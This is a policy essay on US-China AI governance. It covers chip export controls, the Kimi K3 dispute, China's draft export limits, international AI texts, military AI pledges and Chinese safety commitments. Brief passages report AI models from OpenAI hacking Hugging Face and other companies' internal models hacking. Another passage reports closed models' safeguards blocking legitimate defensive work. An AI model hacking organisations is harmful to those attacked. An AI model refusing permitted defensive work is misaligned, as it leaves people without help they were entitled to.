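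Even a delay of a few months can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. That month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Attackers who later get a similar open-weight model will find fewer flaws to exploit. A six-month delay would help much less against an engineered disease, because developing a vaccine and preparing hospitals usually take longer than correcting code.

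### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models lead in downloads, but many of the officials Capelouto asked about them at a UN conference in Geneva in July were wary. The models' developers hadn't disclosed their training data, and in one test, a DeepSeek-based assistant's answers reflected Beijing's views on Taiwan's chip industry.

Governments are making different choices. Singapore and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, seem fairly comfortable building on Chinese models. Tanzania is developing a national model that local start-ups can build on using either Chinese or American AI, and Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. The American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June encouraged countries to look for alternatives.

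### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot alarmed Silicon Valley when it introduced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the company of using banned chips. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), he said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said that Moonshot had built K3 partly by distillation, using answers from Anthropic's Fable model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports his claim that the company kept changing how it accessed American models, to avoid detection.

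Moonshot didn't respond to a request for comment. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers said there was no good evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, thought Americans should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, though his company had an interest in selling to Chinese developers.

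Five days after the accusation, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that developers everywhere, including in the United States, could now use, copy, change and redistribute the largest open-weight model yet released. Alibaba's cloud business said that K3 was compatible with its chips, and a computing platform with Huawei chips had also adapted to it. Moonshot hasn't said which chips it used for training.

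If Kratsios is right, K3 is evidence that the controls had gaps but still matter, because Moonshot needed American chips and American models. If he is wrong, a Chinese company built a model that alarmed Silicon Valley with less American help than Washington believes, and stricter enforcement would slow the next model less. The US government cannot get the weights back in either case. The November rule added licence requirements for chips going to Thailand, which could make the alleged route harder to use again.

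### What governments can still regulate

A coalition without China can still regulate how Chinese models are hosted and used on its territory, without the developers' cooperation. It could make cloud companies test any model they host and filter dangerous requests. Government agencies could refuse to buy products built on models that have not passed the tests. Regulators could hold a bank or hospital to the same safety rules whichever model it uses, and courts could make a company pay for harm caused by its AI products.

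These measures work best against harms that come through ordinary businesses, such as a lending program that discriminates or a chatbot that misleads children. The businesses have addresses and money, so regulators can inspect them and courts can fine them. People who run a model privately, use a foreign host or hide their identity are much harder to reach. A ban on Chinese models would have the same weakness, and it would also take cheap tools away from people who mean no harm. The harms these measures miss are mostly deliberate misuse, where one person can do great damage.

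For those cases, governments need a control before a model is published or a second barrier afterwards, such as screening DNA orders. Only China can legally compel Chinese developers to withhold a model.

### Beijing's own export limits

In June and July 2026, China's commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including open-weight ones, according to sources quoted by The Straits Times. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that developers register basic open-source tools, submit more advanced ones for security review, and keep the most sensitive models from public release or from use outside China.

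The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and banned exports. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters. But China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely, and its answers to reporters' questions show large exceptions.

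| What leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Answers from a restricted model, through a website, app or programming interface | Exempt |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |
| A new open-weight release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| A restricted model on a Chinese company's own servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| A restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
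| AI technology that writes and alters malicious code | Banned |

Kimi K3 is over the size limit but is exempt because its weights are already public. A successor of the same size would need only an automatic licence. The draft would also ban exports of some AI chip design methods and of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

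Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) took public comments until 15 November. The ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires them to name the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. Within a week, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licences, according to a state media account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

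Automatic licensing lets Beijing see what a company plans to publish, but it doesn't make the model safer. The government could later make approval depend on a test for biological or cyber dangers. The ministry already says the controls are partly meant to keep AI under human control and malicious tools away from "non-state actors". It also has commercial motives, since the same draft restricts ways of making solar panels. The controls could protect Chinese technology from competitors without reducing the risks from Chinese models.

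The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members. American controls favour countries that adopt similar rules, and China would now offer a comparable advantage to members of its own organisation. This gives governments a practical reason to join WAICO, which had so far offered them little beyond training.

The November rule formally repealed a US licensing requirement for exporting certain model weights. The Biden administration had introduced the requirement in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Washington can still restrict particular models, as it did in June.

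### Do the controls buy time or remove China's reason to agree?

Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. Supporters can point out that tighter controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the limits on rented chips. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

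That is good evidence that chip controls don't make agreement impossible, but poor evidence that they produce it. The United States didn't offer to relax the controls in return, and neither government seemed to want AI to be able to start a war on its own. A promise to test open-weight models, or to delay publishing them, would require China to give up far more.

Critics of the controls can point out that when Washington allowed sales of the H200, a fairly advanced chip, Chinese companies ordered few. If China would rather build its own chips, offering more H200s won't win much cooperation. Offering Blackwell chips might, but they would do the most to help China catch up. Permanent restrictions also give China nothing to bargain for, which is the problem Salib and Goldstein's conditional threat was meant to solve.

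Critics say the export controls pushed China to develop its own chips, which will eventually make the controls useless. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls and is still falling further behind. If Huawei's output stays at a few per cent of Nvidia's, access to American chips will remain valuable to China for years. But a widening gap could make Chinese leaders more reluctant to accept a rule that preserves it.

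There is stronger evidence that chip export controls delay China's AI development than that they lead China to agree to rules. Governments have so far made limited use of the delay. In the United States, testing AI models before release is still voluntary at the federal level, and the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

Nobody has tested whether the chip controls can secure an agreement, because Washington hasn't offered to ease them in exchange for a rule on models. It could offer China a fixed number of better chips, for data centres that inspectors can visit, if China required safety tests before developers released large open-weight models. The October draft would give Beijing a legal way to enforce this requirement, by refusing a licence to any model that failed.

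## What happened when China was at the table

A deal that traded chips for safety tests would achieve little if China's involvement in drafting stripped the text of substance, or if China signed it and changed nothing. Governments have written enough AI texts, some with China and some without, to examine how its participation affects the wording. It is harder to judge whether China keeps its promises, because no government has yet made an AI agreement with it that is specific enough to violate. The best evidence comes from China's 2015 pledge about hacking and from Chinese companies' safety commitments.

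### Texts with China and without it

On 30 October 2023 the G7 adopted its Hiroshima code of conduct, and on 1 November the same seven governments signed the Bletchley Declaration with China and 20 other countries. The code lists eleven actions for companies that build advanced AI, including letting outsiders test their models, looking for named dangers such as help with biological weapons, protecting the weights from theft and publishing each model's limitations. The Bletchley signatories only affirmed that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans.

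China's presence does not explain the whole difference. Bletchley had four times as many countries as the G7, and G7 officials had been working on their code since May. The May 2024 AI summit in Seoul is a better comparison. It belonged to the same series as Bletchley, and almost as many signatories backed its ministerial statement: 27 countries and the EU, but not China. The ministers named abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping terrorists make chemical weapons or evading human oversight. They also promised to work on thresholds for these dangers before the next summit.

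That is a little more precise than Bletchley, but it imposed no duty on developers, and the statement from the next summit, in Paris, contained no thresholds. The number of countries was roughly the same, and China's absence coincided with a more precise description of the danger but no stricter rule. The added precision may be partly due to the six extra months governments had to study the subject.

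| Text | China's part | Main demand | Check on compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Absent | Eleven voluntary actions for developers | Since 2025, companies can publish answers to a questionnaire |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Cooperation on identifying risks | None |
| American-drafted UN resolution, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | None |
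| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Work on danger thresholds | None |
| Chinese-drafted UN resolution, July 2024 | Drafted | Help for developing countries | None |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Absent | Legal duty to protect rights, democracy and the rule of law | Members report to one another |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Wider access to AI, with attention to jobs and energy use | None |

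China's co-sponsorship of the March 2024 General Assembly resolution is surprising, because the text calls on states to stop using AI systems that can't operate in line with international human rights law. Read literally, that includes the face recognition Chinese police have used on Uyghurs. But China lost nothing by supporting it, because resolutions of this kind are not binding and nobody was going to check whether states complied.

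Negotiators weakened the Council of Europe's convention, the only binding text in the table, without China's involvement. An early draft applied equally to companies and public bodies. The final version lets each government either apply the treaty's duties to private companies or address the risks from them through other measures. It also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt their national security work. Press reports during the talks attributed much of the pressure to loosen the rules for companies to the United States, which took part as an observer. The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it.

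These comparisons give little support to the idea that China's presence weakens AI texts. They don't rule it out, because Chinese negotiators may have removed sentences from unpublished drafts. No one has asked China to accept much, either. The texts agreed among like-minded countries are voluntary or full of exemptions, so China's negotiators had little to dilute.

### What the United States refused

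About 60 governments, including China, signed the Paris statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance had warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Changing the text to satisfy Britain would have moved it further from what Washington wanted.

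American refusals continued at the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States took part at working level in the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July, but the meeting could not have produced a rule. Under the resolution that created the Dialogue, its co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, so governments don't have to accept or reject an agreed text. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States, which chairs the G20 in 2026, has asked that group not to govern AI.

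On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Altman also wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents.

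Other speakers saw dangers in such rules. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's models hacked his company that summer, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models. Their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open model from China. Neither objection came from Beijing, so negotiators would still have to deal with both if China were excluded.

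Since 2025 the United States has obstructed joint AI texts more often than China has. But the statements China signed required no inspections and no change in how its companies build models, and China declined to endorse a more specific text on military AI.

### Military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. The table lists their outcomes alongside two other texts from the same years.

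| Text | Supporters | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| American political declaration, November 2023 | More than 50 countries | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries | Yes | No |
| Biden-Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | The two presidents | Yes | Yes |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | No | No |

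The Hague text was a general appeal that almost any government could support. The Seoul blueprint was more concrete and included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint. This is the clearest case in AI rule-making of China dropping its support as a text became more specific. Yet the American declaration got weaker without China's involvement. The first version, in February 2023, included a promise of human involvement in every action critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States removed that promise before other governments endorsed the declaration in November.

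Two months after China declined the Seoul blueprint, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could evidently accept the principle, at least in a conversation between two presidents. It may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, or not wanted to join an effort led by American allies. China's choice to agree with one country after declining the group's text fits Barrett's finding that two players can achieve what a larger group can't, though a single example is weak evidence for it.

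Both governments included the Lima statement in their own published accounts, but neither defined control. An officer who has three minutes to approve a strike that software recommends is formally in control, and the two governments set up no way to check how much each other's officers rely on the software.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks and deals on trade and investment, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials did the work on AI between the summits.

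Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, held the first AI dialogue in New York in September, shortly before Xi's visit. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the eighth round of trade talks, CCTV News reported. Including AI in the trade talks gives it a regular place on the agenda, but the same officials are also bargaining over tariffs and chips, which makes it easier for either side to treat AI safety as a concession to withhold. Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to seek a common view on dangers such as runaway AI agents, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

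The two presidents described their positions differently during the Washington visit. Trump posted on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for development that keeps AI under human control. Roytburg noted that Xi's phrase closely resembled what speakers had told the Security Council the day before.

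Both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, though even these accounts differ slightly. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two arrangements but called it artificial intelligence throughout.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular dialogue, next round due in November | White House fact sheet | Official statement |
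| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | Official statement |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent said he expected it | Not in Xinhua's report from either summit |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in a television interview | Not in Xinhua's report from Shenzhen |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in a television interview | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

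Only the dialogue and the channel appear in both columns as agreements, and the channel still lacked basic details two months later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to report the hacking by American companies' internal models that July, and a government could stay silent about such an episode without breaking any agreed term.

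The two militaries may get a more usable arrangement. China's foreign ministry said they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Officers could also use a crisis line for a suspected AI failure, whatever the civilian channel covers.

American officials wanted to keep the dialogue narrow. Kratsios wrote in September that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. A week later the November round was still due, and by early December neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place.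 Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November round, or met without publicity.

Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought AI should have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

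Bessent made his statement about military decisions a day later, on CNBC. As AsiaOne quoted him, he described two different promises. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the start of a large attack. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but the account contains nothing about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

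Bessent may well have reported the conversation correctly, but China's silence in November is a reason to treat the military understanding as weaker than the nuclear one. The Lima statement shows that China will publish such a promise when it wants to. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did approve a joint declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. It promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said it would not force any country to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

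### The 2015 promise on hacking

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The promise was more specific than anything China has signed on AI, and it came while Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that had profited from stolen secrets. That November the G20's leaders, including China's, adopted a clearly worded version of the same rule.

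In June 2016 FireEye, a private American security firm, published a study of 262 network break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. The number of networks these groups were active in each month had fallen from more than 60 to fewer than ten. The decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it, though it may have prolonged it. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces.

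Signs of cheating also appeared early. Within a month of the agreement, CrowdStrike, another American security firm, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with carrying out a long campaign of hacking companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

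FireEye's count may overstate the fall in Chinese hacking, because the work was moving from military units to the security ministry, whose hackers were better at hiding. AI monitoring would face the same problem. Whether a theft broke the agreement also depended on its motive. An investigator can show that someone copied a jet engine design but may never learn whether the state ordered the theft to help a manufacturer.

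On a generous reading, China largely kept the promise for two years or so and then broke it as relations soured. By 2018 it was facing American tariffs anyway, and good behaviour online no longer protected it from much. The two-producer example shows how little such a short period of compliance would be worth for AI. Suppose the outsider follows the common rule for two years, then returns to its old 4% risk while the insider continues to comply:

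ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − 0.0494)² × (1 − 0.064)⁸ ≈ 47%

The risk would have been about 48% if the outsider had never complied, and 40% if it had complied fully. An agreement therefore has to keep its rewards and penalties in place for as long as it is supposed to last. The American sanctions over missile parts fell short in the same way.

### What Chinese companies promised

Companies made safety commitments of their own at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including Zhipu, the Chinese start-up now called Z.ai. Four more joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining those thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025.

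METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. All had signed at Seoul, and none was Chinese. The other eight signatories included the three from China. If nationality had made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight is:

8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 ≈ 0.05

Such an unlikely result suggests that something about the Chinese companies mattered, but there were only three of them, and nationality may not have been the reason. They had less money than Google or Microsoft, and other governments didn't visibly press them to deliver. Five companies from elsewhere had also missed the deadline. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee good conduct. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model before publishing details of its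 safety tests.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, also promised through a domestic industry alliance to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about those models. They did not promise to name thresholds at which they would stop. In September 2025 DeepSeek published safety test results for R1 in the journal *Nature*, almost eight months after it had released the weights. Judging by Anthropic's count for 2025, few other Chinese laboratories had published any.

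In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that had not signed at Seoul, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The three Chinese signatories had promised something close to this, so a lack of Chinese expertise is a poor explanation for their failure to deliver.

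### Rules China enforces at home

China regulates its AI companies much more tightly than one would expect from the international documents it has signed. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The regulator can make a company suspend a service. In the first phase of a campaign that spring, it took action against more than 3,500 AI apps and other products.

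Technical requirements published in 2024 set numerical thresholds for the assessment. Testers ask the model at least 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by having its model avoid every sensitive subject. Testers also sample ordinary answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable.

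China can therefore clearly write and enforce a precise rule for AI developers. But the scored tests mainly concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of other people's rights. A model could pass them without anyone finding out whether it can help design a pathogen. The 2023 rules also exclude companies that develop AI without offering a service to the public in China, so they don't stop a developer from publishing model weights for people elsewhere to download.

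Foreign governments that want to discuss those dangers usually meet a different Chinese body. In February 2025, around the Paris summit, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Scott Singer and two colleagues studied it for the Carnegie Endowment that year and concluded that its main job was to represent China in international discussions rather than to test models for the government.

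CnAISDA has no power to make a company hand over a model. Its British and American counterparts also rely mostly on voluntary access, so this lack of power is not evidence of bad faith. But if CnAISDA's scientists agreed with foreign experts on how to test a model for biological dangers, Chinese companies could ignore what they agreed. Getting a binding promise would require negotiating with a regulator that has power over the companies, such as the Cyberspace Administration.
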